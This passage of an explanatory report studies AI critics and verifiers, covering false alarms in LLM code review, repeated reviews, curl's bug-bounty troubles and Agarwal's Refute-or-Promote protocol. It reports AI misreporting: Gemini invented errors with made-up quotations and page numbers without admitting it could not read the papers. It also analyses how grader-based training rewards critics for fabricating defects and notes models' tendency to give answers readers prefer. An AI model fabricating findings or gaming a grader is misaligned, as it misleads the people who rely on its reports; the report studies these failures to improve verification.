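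The layout of the full prompt may be part of the cause. The model had to give its verdict before its explanation, so writing the explanation can't have caused it to reject the program. But only a "no" gave it something to explain and repair in the remaining steps. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected a program that the explanation described favourably.

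Models also caught more faulty programs with the more demanding prompts, but they raised many more false alarms. When the full prompt replaced the plain question, GPT-4o's false alarms on MBPP rose from 184 to 451, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra faulty program caught.

Requiring a fix also shifted the threshold of other models, making them readier to object but not noticeably better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's sensitivity on MBPP, calculated from its two error rates, was 1.29 under both prompts. Gemini's went from 1.66 to 1.69, and Mistral's fell from 1.34 to 1.06.

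Jin and Chen (August 2025) had already reported this effect in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, which tested three models on correct programs only. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 48% of programs with the plain question and 89% with the full prompt. The later study's rates for the same model and collection were 26% and 73%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact rates.

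Longer instructions do not always have this effect. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions, using newer models. On astrophysics papers, the long version lowered GPT-5.5's share of false objections from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised Claude Opus 4.7's from 1.0% to 5.2%. On machine-learning papers, it raised the share for all three models given both versions. The share can rise even when the number of false objections falls. GPT-5.5 went from 12 false objections out of 131 to 9 out of 69, because the long instructions mostly removed general objections, which are rarely wrong.

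### Using the fix as evidence

Jin and Chen's remedy, the fix-guided filter, still requires a model to propose a fix when it rejects a program. The filter then runs the original and the fixed program on the tests that come with the task and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the program, because the fix was unnecessary |
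| Passes | Fails | Accepts the program, because the fix would damage it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the task's own tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice; keeps the rejection if nothing is settled |

The filter cut the average share of correct programs that the five models rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. It also let a few more faulty programs through. GPT-4o, for example, accepted none of the faulty HumanEval programs without the filter and 1.8% of them with it.

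The filter has a large advantage in this experiment because it can run tests designed to tell correct programs from faulty ones. Anyone who has such tests could run them without using a critic. The result shows that running a program is a better check than reading it, but this doesn't help a hospital check a weekend plan that it can't try out in advance.

A weaker version of the idea needs no tests. The hospital can ask a critic how it would repair the plan and then compare the repair with the plan. If the critic that reported a missing backup proposes "back up the records on Friday evening", and the plan's first line already says to do that, the reported defect does not exist. Jin and Chen did not test this version. It would be safer to request the repair in a separate message after the verdict, since the demand for a fix raised the false alarms.

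### Asking again

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested the effect of asking for another review, using the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted defects as the studies of fresh context and mixed model families. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece and wrote follow-up questions, a separate session answered them, and a new session reviewed the piece again. Song varied how much of this exchange the new session saw. The figures are averages per piece of work.

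| Reviews | True findings | Repeats of a true finding | False alarms | All findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 1.43 | 5.23 | 9.3 | 37.6% |
| Two, with the questions in view | 2.96 | 3.27 | 9.17 | 15.4 | 29.3% |
| Two, with questions and answers in view | 3.03 | 3.70 | 8.47 | 15.2 | 30.3% |
| Two, with only the work in view | 3.10 | 5.60 | 9.70 | 18.4 | 26.3% |

The second review found a few more real defects and many more false ones. Song's F1 overstates the loss somewhat, because it penalises repeats that an audit would merge. If we drop the repeats and recalculate from the averages, the gap between one review and two reviews with questions and answers shrinks from about 7 points to about 4.

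Song attributes the false alarms to pressure to report more defects. The first review finds the easy ones, so a reviewer asked for more invents some. In one example, the second review of a program produced seven new findings. One was real, and the other six were guesses about speed, matters of style or hypothetical cases.

A simpler explanation is that every review produces some false alarms, so two reviews produce more than one. When the second reviewer saw only the work, the two reviews together produced 18.4 findings, almost exactly twice the 9.3 from a single review. That reviewer wasn't shown the earlier review, so it was under no pressure to find something new, yet it added the most false alarms, 4.47 per piece. The reviewer that saw the questions and answers and was told to look for new errors added only 3.24. If pressure were the main cause, we would expect the reviewer told to find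 new errors to add more false alarms than the one that saw only the work.

The second reviewer was not noticeably less accurate than the first. False alarms made up 56% of the findings in a single review and 55% of those that the reviewer with questions and answers added. The new findings look so poor because most of the second reviewer's true findings repeat what the first had already reported.

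Some of the false alarms may also have been real defects. Song's scoring program recognises only planted defects, but Claude wrote the 30 pieces and may have left other mistakes in them. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged all of them false, but the single reviews alone produced roughly 470 unmatched findings. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), however, describes a study in which Lovering and colleagues examined the unplanted items that models had flagged in technical papers and judged a large majority to be genuine errors.

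Scoring may therefore explain part of the gap between Song's results and those of *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which found that, for most systems, under 10% of objections were clearly false. That study used models and automatic checks to judge each objection to an unaltered paper on its merits, and put doubtful objections in a separate category. Song's method overstates the problem, but this one may understate it by as much, because AI judges can be too generous, as Jain and colleagues showed with feedback on student programs.

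If some of the reported defects were real but unplanted, a second review would be more valuable than its F1 suggests, but this wouldn't support the idea that pressure causes false reports. The experiment probably shows ordinary errors accumulating over repeated reviews. Pressure may contribute in individual cases, but the averages give no reason to assume it.

Whether to ask again then depends on how much harm a missed defect would do. By Song's count, the second review with questions and answers found 0.37 new planted defects per piece and added 3.24 false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each new defect. Nine false alarms would be worth accepting to catch the early erasure of the hospital's records, but probably not to catch a defect in a routine document.

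Song recommends running separate reviews in parallel and keeping only the findings that at least two of three reviewers report. This gave an F1 of 39.3%, slightly above the 37.6% for one review. Like any majority rule, it works better with copies of one critic than with critics that look for different kinds of defects.

### Too much to read, or nothing at all

Parekh and colleagues planted errors in published papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Some were spelling mistakes, some reversed a claim, and some were absurd, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". The researchers scored the model on 180 of these errors.

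| Test | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 |

In the large batches, the model filled in the table the researchers had requested without reporting that it was failing. It listed errors such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers, supposed quotations and reasons, but none of these phrases appears in any of the papers. The model had apparently inferred what kind of error was expected and produced more of that kind.

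Parekh and colleagues interpret this as a collapse caused by larger batches, but the design makes that doubtful. The model received the 48 papers in six batches of eight. It had found 15 of 21 errors in one of the small batches, which contained seven papers, so one extra paper is unlikely to have caused the collapse. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and it may have failed to open some without reporting it. The researchers name this as the study's main weakness. They also used only one model and one scored run of each test.

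Under either explanation, a critic that lacks the text may write the findings it expects the text to contain. If the hospital's plan refers to a separate network specification that the critic can't open, it may make up a network speed. Pasting the specification into the brief is safer than linking to it.

Splitting a document into small pieces avoids overloading the critic but gives it more chances to report a false defect. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, a method that examined the rules in small units reported 221 contradictions, of which three were real.

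Even an accurate critic produces mostly false alarms when real defects are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for education and runs 21 AI judges on their output. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a serious defect. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs then raises about ten false alarms for each real defect.

### Orders to find something

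BMad Method makes a reviewer halt after finding nothing. Its documentation argues that this rule prevents skimming and warns about invented problems, but offers no measurements of either.

A fixed quota forces a critic to report bad findings when it exceeds the number of real defects. Leaving aside the open question about copying time, the hospital plan has two real defects, so a critic that must report three different defects has to include at least one that is false or trivial. The critic assigned to recovery has to include two, because only one of the real defects, the early erasure, concerns recovery.

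One easily missed sentence in a prompt can set a quota for findings. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) contains two nearly identical prompts for picking out inconsistent sentences from a list of suspects. One lets the model return an empty list, and the other adds, "You must output at least 1 sentence." When every sentence on the list is consistent, a model that obeys the second prompt has to flag at least one of them wrongly.

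BMad Method's rule is milder than a quota, since a reviewer that finds nothing can explain why. But if the person in charge sends every empty report back for another attempt, the reviewer is under a quota in practice.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, an instruction to look for missing premises more than doubled false alarms on sound reasoning. That instruction named only one kind of defect. A general instruction to find problems might cause fewer false alarms, or it might cause just as many, spread across every kind of defect.

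### Leading questions

A user can also push a critic to report defects that do not exist by hinting that something is wrong. In Song's experiments, the user thanked the reviewer after its first review, suggested that it might have missed something, and asked it to check again with a focus on parts it had not mentioned. This second review in the same session scored significantly lower than a single review in a fresh session.

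The hint may not be the cause, because the reviewer was also working in a long conversation and had just been told to look away from its earlier findings, including the true ones. Song did not run the same second review without the hint, so the study can't separate the three influences.

Hints can also redirect a critic's attention. In a pilot for the experiment with repeated rounds, Song asked the second reviewer to check whether the answers to the earlier questions were correct. The reviewers began to criticise the answers instead of the work, and in one case three of four new findings were about the answers. Song then told reviewers to treat the answers as background only, but false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. At the hospital, a critic that reads "the network team will be on call" might complain that the reply gives no phone number, which is not a defect in the plan.

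These experiments used vague hints, so they don't show how often a critic would agree with a specific wrong suspicion, such as "I think the plan has no backup". The code reviewers described earlier stopped finding one kind of flaw after reading that the code had passed an analysis, which suggests that a firm statement can override what a model reads. Parekh and colleagues connect the invented errors in their study to a similar tendency of models to give the answer they expect a reader to prefer.

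Researchers could easily test whether critics defer to a user's suspicions by giving them a sound plan, having the user falsely claim that a particular step is missing, and counting how many critics agree. Until then, the director should phrase suspicions as open questions. For example, the director could ask "What happens to a booking made on Saturday?", which directs the critic to the plan, instead of "We're going to lose bookings, aren't we?", which suggests the conclusion.

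### Rewards for finding faults

A model's training can have the same effect as an order in its prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a critic gains 1 point for each finding the grader accepts and loses 1 point for each it rejects. If $p$ is the probability that a finding is true, $q$ is the probability that the grader accepts a false one, and the grader accepts every true one, the expected reward is

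$$p + (1-p)(2q-1)$$

If the grader never accepts a false finding ($q = 0$), the critic gains on average only from reporting findings that are more likely true than false. If the grader accepts half of all false findings, a false finding earns zero on average, so any finding with some chance of being true is worth reporting. If the grader accepts three quarters of them, the critic earns half a point on average even for a finding that is certainly false.

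Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback, so a poor grader could realistically accept three quarters of a critic's false findings. Training a critic against such a grader would reward it for inventing plausible defects. The remedy is a better grader or a heavier penalty for rejected findings, but a heavy penalty also teaches the critic to withhold true findings it is unsure of. McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off in CriticGPT, their trained code critic, which invented more bugs when they made it more thorough.

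Training a model to imitate human reviewers may also lead it to report false defects. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested two small open models built for reviewing papers, one trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Both found fewer than 3% of the planted errors and had the highest rates of false objections. Conference reviewers normally list weaknesses whatever the quality of the paper, so a model can learn to write such lists without learning to detect errors. The two models' small size could also explain their results, since the other systems used much larger models.

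People who use AI critics can have the same incentive. Some software projects pay a bounty for reports of security flaws. A false report usually takes little effort to send, but someone at the project has to read it. Agarwal reports that the software project curl permanently closed its bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports confirmed as real flaws below 5%.

### What a better prompt can do

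The best-tested remedies change the order of the critic's work. Jin and Chen (2025) replaced the demand for a fix with one of two instructions. Under the first, the model lists everything the requirement calls for and then checks the program against each item. Under the second, it describes what the program should do, then what it actually does, and compares the two. The table again shows the share of correct programs rejected.

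| Model | HumanEval, plain question | List first | Compare | MBPP, plain question | List first | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 28.0% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9% | 32.3% | 26.2% | 33.5% | 30.9% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | 17.1% | 22.0% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Both prompts usually helped, but listing the demands first made GPT-4o considerably worse on MBPP. A more serious limitation is that every program in the study was correct. A prompt that made a model approve everything would have scored perfectly, so the study can't show whether the new prompts also make models miss more defects.

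Listing requirements first is easy to adapt to a plan. For a hospital's plan, the critic lists what the plan has to achieve, using only the frozen goals, and the director reads the list before the critic continues. If the critic has invented a requirement, such as approval by two managers, the director can strike it out before any finding depends on it.

A critic that must report a defect is certain to raise a false alarm on sound work. Allowing it to answer "no defect found" removes that certainty, so the option is sensible even without a test, but it isn't enough. The standard prompt in Song's study of mixed families told reviewers to find errors *if* there were any, and most of their findings still matched no planted defect. The same prompt also asked whether anything was missing, and a critic can always answer yes to that.

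Requiring critics to quote the plan works well against invented phrases. Parekh and colleagues recommend checking automatically that every quoted passage appears in the source, which would have rejected all of the invented phrases in their experiment. Requiring a quotation doesn't help with "There is no backup", because nobody can quote a missing line. When a critic claims that a step is missing, it could instead quote the goal that the step would serve and list the lines where it looked. The critic would then have to look at the line for Friday at 20:00.

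A quotation also doesn't prove that a finding follows from the quoted words. In a later study, Jin and Chen propose that a critic cite the exact requirement it believes the program violates and give a concrete case in which the program fails, but they did not test this. Qiu and Gill tested a similar demand for disputed findings, and it improved their protocol's results. At the hospital, the concrete case would be a patient who books on Saturday at 10:00. A critic that can't construct such a case should label its finding a question.

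Softer wording may reduce false alarms but also make a critic miss real defects. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes how MagicSchool softened its judges' prompts but kept a set of severe failures that every judge must still catch. The hospital can run the same check with one altered plan in which staff erase the old system on Friday, before making the backup. If a critic with the new brief approves that plan, the brief is too soft.

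## How findings are verified

If the person who runs the critics doesn't check which findings are true, whoever receives the findings has to. The maintainers of curl, a free program for moving data over the internet, have described what that is like.

### What unverified reports cost curl

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported security flaws in it, and it went on to pay more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In "The end of the curl bug-bounty", a post in the *Tag Archives* of his blog, the project's founder Daniel Stenberg explains why the payments ended on 31 January 2026. In earlier years over 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg blames invented reports written by AI, poor reports from people whom AI had probably misled, and reporters who argued stubbornly for weak findings. He had already complained in *Death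 by a thousand slops* (2025) that the AI reports exhausted the team.

Stenberg suspected that the bounties attracted bad reports. But HackerOne, which handled the reports, saw no similar rise at other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, so money can't be the whole explanation.

The reports did improve after the payments ended. curl accepted reports through GitHub for a month, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By late April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), invented reports were no longer a problem and 15% to 16% of reports described a real vulnerability. Almost every report now involved AI, so better AI tools probably account for much of the improvement.

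The reports improved, but they also arrived about twice as fast as in 2025, so the workload did not fall. Someone has to verify each claim and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the curl team also writes a fix, works out when the mistake entered the code and publishes a warning. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this. The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, curl has handled the less serious reports in public since 26 October, partly so that outsiders can help assess them.

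In two cases, curl's team rechecked findings that had already gone through some verification. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a later scan by OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source software.

| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | curl agreed | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
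| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos report labelled its five findings "confirmed" after the tool rechecked each one by rereading the code in its main session. Three of them concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, but rereading the code would not reveal that it was documented.

OSS Scanner supplied more evidence, including material for reproducing each finding. Of its 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only five (11%) to a vulnerability. One of the others had the facts backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. Some of the disagreement arose because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability. Precision is still 91% if any real problem counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do, so a verifier has to check a finding's severity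 as well as its truth.

In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same service, OSS Scanner, reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, with a complete setup for reproducing it. The curl team confirmed it within hours.

### Four kinds of support

A verifier can ask what supports a finding before deciding whether to believe it. The table ranks four kinds of support from weakest to strongest, with examples from the two real defects in the hospital plan.

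| Support | Example | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument alone | "Two hours is too short to discover a fault" | The finding is plausible | The argument may rest on a false assumption |
| Quotation from the work | The critic quotes the line for Sunday at 20:00 | The plan contains the step | Another passage may change what the step means |
| Independent attempt to refute | A second agent looks for another way back to the old records and finds none | The obvious counterarguments fail | Both agents may share an assumption |
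| Reproduced failure | In a rehearsal, a booking made after the backup is missing from the new system | The failure occurs under these conditions | The test may be faulty, or the failure may not matter |

An argument alone is weak evidence for a finding because a language model can argue fluently for something false. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites a test in which researchers asked models to prove theorems that had been altered to make them false. The strongest model produced a confident "proof" about 29% of the time.

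A quotation gives the verifier a place to look, but even an accurate quotation can support a false finding. Agarwal had agents search the official definition of the programming language C++ for mistakes. Several of them confirmed a defect that was actually a deliberate decision by the language's designers. The decision was recorded only in a list of changes between two versions of a proposal, so the agents could quote the definition correctly and still mistake the decision for a defect.

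An independent attempt to refute a finding can catch errors of reasoning. On wolfSSL, an encryption library, three of Agarwal's agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about the order of a number's bytes. A more capable agent that had not seen their reasoning noticed the mistake. This check works less well when the agents run on similar models, which tend to make the same errors.

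Reproducing a failure is the strongest support for a finding because the outcome no longer depends on anyone's interpretation. The fix-guided filter for code reviews also relies on reproduction. But one test on wolfSSL appeared to confirm that the library leaked secret information, when the test had only detected its own calculation. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the behaviour of the program under examination. Someone rehearsing the hospital's migration could make the same mistake by comparing the new system with a list of bookings that the rehearsal had changed.

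### Refute-or-Promote, stage by stage

Agarwal combined all four kinds of support in Refute-or-Promote, a procedure for deciding which suspected defects to report to a program's maintainers. Before any review, three research agents collect past flaws in the program and in similar ones, and an analysis of the editing history identifies the parts that changed most in the past year. At least three agents then search different parts of the program for defects, each with different background material. They must also explain why each candidate defect might not be exploitable. Later searches use lessons from the candidates that passed or failed.

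Each candidate then goes through four stages.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they see | What lets the candidate pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues for the finding, two against | The opponents see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning | A plausible way to exploit the flaw, and no refutation based on the code |
| B | Two agents argue for, three against | One advocate sees the full record and the other starts fresh; the opponents see the full record, the claim alone, or a selective summary | A coordinating agent weighs both sides |
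| C | Agents run a test, and others challenge the severity | The running program | The test reproduces the flaw |
| D | One or more critics from another model family | A short summary and pointers into the code | The critics do not refute the finding |

Advocates argue for a finding so that the panel doesn't reject real defects. In stage A, their opponents don't see the advocates' reasoning, so that a persuasive account doesn't influence them. In stage B, one opponent comes from a more capable tier of models. Agarwal gives more weight to disagreement from an agent that started fresh than to agreement among agents that saw the same record.

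Stage C adds evidence from tests, which argument can't provide. When a test needs more than one ordinary computer, agents set up rented machines to run it. A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test may go on to stage D with a warning attached, but a test must confirm it before anyone reports it. The agents challenging severity lowered the score in eight of nine measured cases. That fits curl's experience of exaggerated findings, but agents told to challenge a score would tend to lower it anyway, so the reductions don't prove that the lower scores were right.

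Stage D is meant to catch mistakes that models from the same family tend to share. Critics from another family rejected about five candidates that had passed every earlier check, or about 3% of all rejections. On libfuse, a library for building file systems, a model from another family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that same-family reviewers had approved, and three bugs those reviewers had missed. If a critic refutes only part of a finding, the finding returns to an earlier stage for correction. A person checks the remaining findings before they go to the maintainers, and can overrule the agents.

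The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. Stage A rejected about 63% of all candidates, and stage B rejected about 42% of the rest. Together, they rejected about 134, which leaves almost none for the later stages, although stage D reportedly rejected five. The figures are approximate because Agarwal assigned rejections to stages afterwards and combined campaigns that followed different procedures. The agents rejected a similar share, 25 of 30 candidates (83%), on wolfSSL and the colour library lcms2, where Agarwal applied the final protocol more uniformly.

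### The flaw that ten reviewers confirmed

The mandatory test is a response to a mistake in which agents reported that part of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was vulnerable to a Bleichenbacher attack. In this attack, someone sends many altered versions of an encrypted message and watches how the receiver responds. The decrypted message contains padding, filler in a fixed format. If the receiver responds differently to valid and invalid padding, the attacker can use the differences to gradually recover the secret content.

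All ten dedicated reviewers, including one from a senior tier of models, confirmed the flaw. They assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key to the message. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding yields a wrong key. Decryption then fails at a later check, and the attacker sees the same result as with invalid padding.

Another agent, in a fresh context, built OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker could learn nothing from them, and the reported flaw did not exist.

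Agarwal gives two counts of the agents that were wrong. In the detailed account of the case, the campaign used more than 80 agents, and ten dedicated ones confirmed the flaw. In the introduction and conclusion, more than 80 endorsed it unanimously. Ten is the safer number because it comes from the account that describes what the reviewers did.

Agarwal traces the mistake partly to a habit from the work on C++, where agents could only reason about a text. They kept reasoning about OpenSSL even though they could have run it. The error predates the final protocol, so it doesn't show that a finding can get past stage C.

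### The flaw that every reviewer rejected

Reviewers made the opposite mistake with lcms2. One of its calculations could produce a number too large for the space set aside for it, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. The reviewers unanimously decided not to report the flaw because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver one.

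An agent with a different task then searched the file's possible dimensions. It found a combination that triggered the flaw with 4.8 kilobytes, about 36,000 times less. A person overruled the rejection, and the flaw became a publicly registered vulnerability.

The reviewers were probably right that a 174-megabyte file was impractical, but they wrongly assumed that no smaller file would work. A rejection is also a claim and needs support. A verifier that dismisses the hospital's finding about copying time because 46 hours sounds like plenty has only an argument to support its rejection.

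Agarwal suggests that after every unanimous rejection, a new agent that has not seen the discussion should try to confirm the finding. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would miss real findings that most, but not all, reviewers rejected. The clinicians' check in Fox and colleagues' study suggested that wrong rejections may be common under a strict rule.

### How far the results go

Agarwal, an expert in the field, ran the whole procedure alone, and nobody has repeated it independently. The language models cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting Agarwal's own labour. Agarwal considers human judgement essential for reinstating wrongly rejected findings and for writing new rules after a failure, so someone without that expertise might get worse results from the same agents.

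Agarwal wrote the protocol down after most of the work was done, partly as a list of 56 rules drawn from failures on OpenSSL, so earlier successes can't count as successes of the final version. The choice of program also mattered. About 15 agents found two registered vulnerabilities in libfuse, while more than 80 found none in Chrome.

We don't know whether the arguing agents improve the final list once a test is mandatory, or mainly reduce the number of weak candidates to test, because there was no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a procedure at a time to see what each contributes. That reduction could be worthwhile by itself, since testing 36 candidates takes much less work than testing 171. An ablation could also show whether the arguing agents discard real defects that a test would have confirmed, as nearly happened with lcms2.

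Agarwal did not measure recall either, so nobody knows how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real or how many defects the hunters missed. The precision of the surviving findings is also uncertain. Agarwal lists four registered vulnerabilities, one of them still confidential, and eight security fixes that maintainers accepted without registering a vulnerability. If all twelve came from the 36 surviving candidates, outsiders had accepted a third of the survivors. Some of the rest may be real but still awaiting a decision.

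### Why a rejection rate is not precision

Suppose critics produce 100 findings, of which 20 are real, and a verifier keeps 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones. It then keeps 18 real findings and 16 false ones. Precision rises from 20% to 53% (18/34), and two real findings are lost.

This verifier rejected 66 findings, but readers can tell little about its quality from that number alone. The table shows what happens if the same verifier receives better or worse findings.

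| Real findings among 100 | Real ones kept | False ones kept | Share rejected | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 19 | 76.5% | 19% |
| 20 | 18 | 16 | 66% | 53% |
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 45% | 82% |

The verifier rejects the most when the findings are worst, which is also when the list it passes on is least reliable. A high rejection rate may just mean that the critics produced many bad findings. In the work on the C++ definition, about 20 of 23 candidates survived the same general kind of review, compared with 5 of 30 on lcms2 and wolfSSL. Nearly all of the 20 were small editorial corrections, which are much easier to get right than security flaws.

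Verifiers with the same rejection rate can also differ widely in precision. Suppose two verifiers each reject 79 of the 100 findings in the original example. One might keep 18 real findings and 3 false ones, for a precision of 86%. The other, choosing at random, would keep about 4 real findings and 17 false ones, leaving precision at about 20%.

What matters is how much more often the verifier keeps a real finding than a false one. In terms of odds,

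$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of real findings kept}}{\text{share of false findings kept}}$$

The original odds are 20 real findings to 80 false ones, or 0.25. The verifier passes 90% of real findings and 20% of false ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. This raises them to 1.125, a precision of 53%. A second verifier with the same rates but unrelated mistakes raises the odds to about 5.1 and precision to 84%, leaving about 16 of the 20 real findings. If the second verifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, precision stays at 53%.

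A count of successes cannot replace these rates, because calculating precision also requires the number of false findings. Stenberg credits the security company Aisle, which examined curl with AI tools, with 35 published vulnerabilities and praises the accuracy of its findings. But Agarwal noted in April 2026 that Aisle had reported more than 100 registered vulnerabilities across various programs without publishing a false alarm rate.

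A person can estimate how many real findings were rejected by checking a random sample of the rejections, but a small sample can easily miss them. In the example, 2 of the 66 rejected findings are real, and a random sample of 20 has only about a 52% chance of including at least one of them. If time is short, it is better to start with the rejected findings that would cause serious or irreversible harm if true. At the hospital, a rejected objection to the erasure would be checked before one about the wording of a step.

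### Statistical tests and proofs

Findings about something other than a program need a different kind of test. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to criticise statistical models of data. The critic turns its criticism into a quantity, which a computer calculates for the real data and for many artificial datasets generated by the statistical model. The criticism has support if the real value would be very unusual among the artificial ones.

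Suppose the hospital has a model of weekend bookings, and a critic objects that real weekends vary more than the model predicts. Someone measures the variation over the past year, then uses the model to generate 1,000 artificial years. If only four of them vary at least as much as the real one, the p-value is about 0.004. A critic that tries ten criticisms has ten chances to get a low p-value by luck, so a cautious verifier would divide the usual limit of 0.05 by ten, giving 0.005. The objection would still pass, since 0.004 is below that limit.

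Such a test guards against criticisms based on random noise, but it can't show whether a discrepancy matters. With enough data, even a trivial difference between a model and reality produces a tiny p-value. The hospital would still have to judge whether the extra variation affects its staffing, much as curl's maintainers have to judge whether a reproducible bug endangers anyone.

Mathematical arguments are also hard to verify because a wrong proof can look exactly like a right one. Koren used Claude Opus 4.8 in three ways on one problem from economic theory, how to design incentives that discourage people from manipulating university grades.

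| Method | How the work was checked |
|---|---|
| Single pass | The model followed strict rules for writing proofs and checked itself |
| Adversarial pair | OpenAI's Codex tried to break each result, a person sorted its objections, and simulations tested the claims |
| Project with several agents | Separate agents handled literature, proofs and code, and a reviewer had to approve each result |

The adversarial pair found three false claims in its own work. One was that the payments in its scheme would balance, leaving no deficit. Koren argues that a confident single pass would have let this claim through. But the actual single pass worked on a different scheme and correctly did not claim that its payments balanced. Strict writing rules can therefore prevent some of the errors a second model would otherwise have to catch, although a model can't flag a mistake it hasn't detected.

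The reviewer in the larger project rejected an entire part of the work, a scheme to reward teachers for honest grading. Each teacher's score did not depend on what that teacher had observed about a student, so honest grades earned no more than dishonest ones. The rejection is well supported, because anyone can check the scheme's definition and the theory of such rewards predicts the failure.

Koren found that the most polished result, the single pass, had undergone the least checking. The project's output looked rougher because the agents had marked the gaps in their proofs. This is a useful warning for readers of AI findings, but the comparison rests on one problem and one operator. Koren also states that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified, so the three exposed claims are a minimum and the number of errors the verifiers missed is unknown. AI verifiers can miss errors in proofs.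 Koren cites a test in which AI judges gave nearly perfect scores to some demonstrably false derivations.

Two of the three runs separately produced the same unexpected formula for how one decision about courses or grading affects the information in everyone's grades. Koren takes this agreement as a reason to trust the formula. It is some evidence, but both runs used the same model, and Agarwal's ten reviewers also agreed about OpenSSL. A proof assistant, which mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, could settle whether the formula follows from the assumptions, but economists do not yet routinely write their theories in a form it can check.

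## Auditing plans that cannot be tested in advance

Agarwal's agents settled the argument about OpenSSL by building the program and running three test cases. Nobody can test the hospital's weekend plan this way, because its steps lie in the future and the last one erases the records a second attempt would need. The plan also leaves details open, such as who starts the copy, and it depends on people who may fall ill or depart from it. People may also disagree about what a plan should achieve, whereas a program normally has a specification to test it against.

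### Four kinds of objection

A verifier can start by asking what would settle an objection. For the hospital plan, the answer differs from one objection to the next.

| Objection | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "No step carries over the bookings made after Friday at 20:00" | Missing step | Reading the plan |
| "The copy may not finish in 46 hours" | Missing measurement | A trial copy |
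| "Staff will not know the new system by Monday" | Forecast | Monday; until then, evidence can only change the odds |
| "Keeping every booking matters more than finishing this month" | Disagreement about aims | A decision by the director |

One finding can mix several kinds of claim. In the finding about early erasure, a verifier can confirm by reading the plan that staff erase the old system two hours after the switch. How long faults in the new system take to appear is a forecast, and the director must decide whether a month of running both systems is worth the money. A verifier that treats the whole finding as a forecast may reject it as unprovable, even though the first part is certain and the repair is cheap. It is better to give each part its own verdict.

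No verifier can settle a disagreement about aims, but a critic can still show that two of the hospital's stated goals conflict. If the frozen goals require that no booking disappears and that the clinics never stop taking bookings, a single backup on Friday can't satisfy both.

### Tracking preconditions and effects

A formal plan checker comes closest to running a plan. Someone first describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and its effects, the facts it changes. The checker starts from the initial situation and goes through the actions in order. If a precondition is false, the plan fails at that action. If every action is possible, the program checks whether the final situation meets the goals. Researchers usually write planning problems in a language called PDDL and check the plans with a program called VAL.

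The table below applies the check to the hospital. It needs an extra row for patients who keep booking, because only listed actions change the world in this kind of planning, and the original plan leaves those bookings out.

| Action | Precondition | Does it hold? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the records | The old system is running | Yes | The backup holds every booking so far |
| Copy to the new system | A backup exists | Yes | The new system holds what the backup holds |
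| Clinics take weekend bookings | The old system is running | Yes | The old system holds bookings that the new one lacks |
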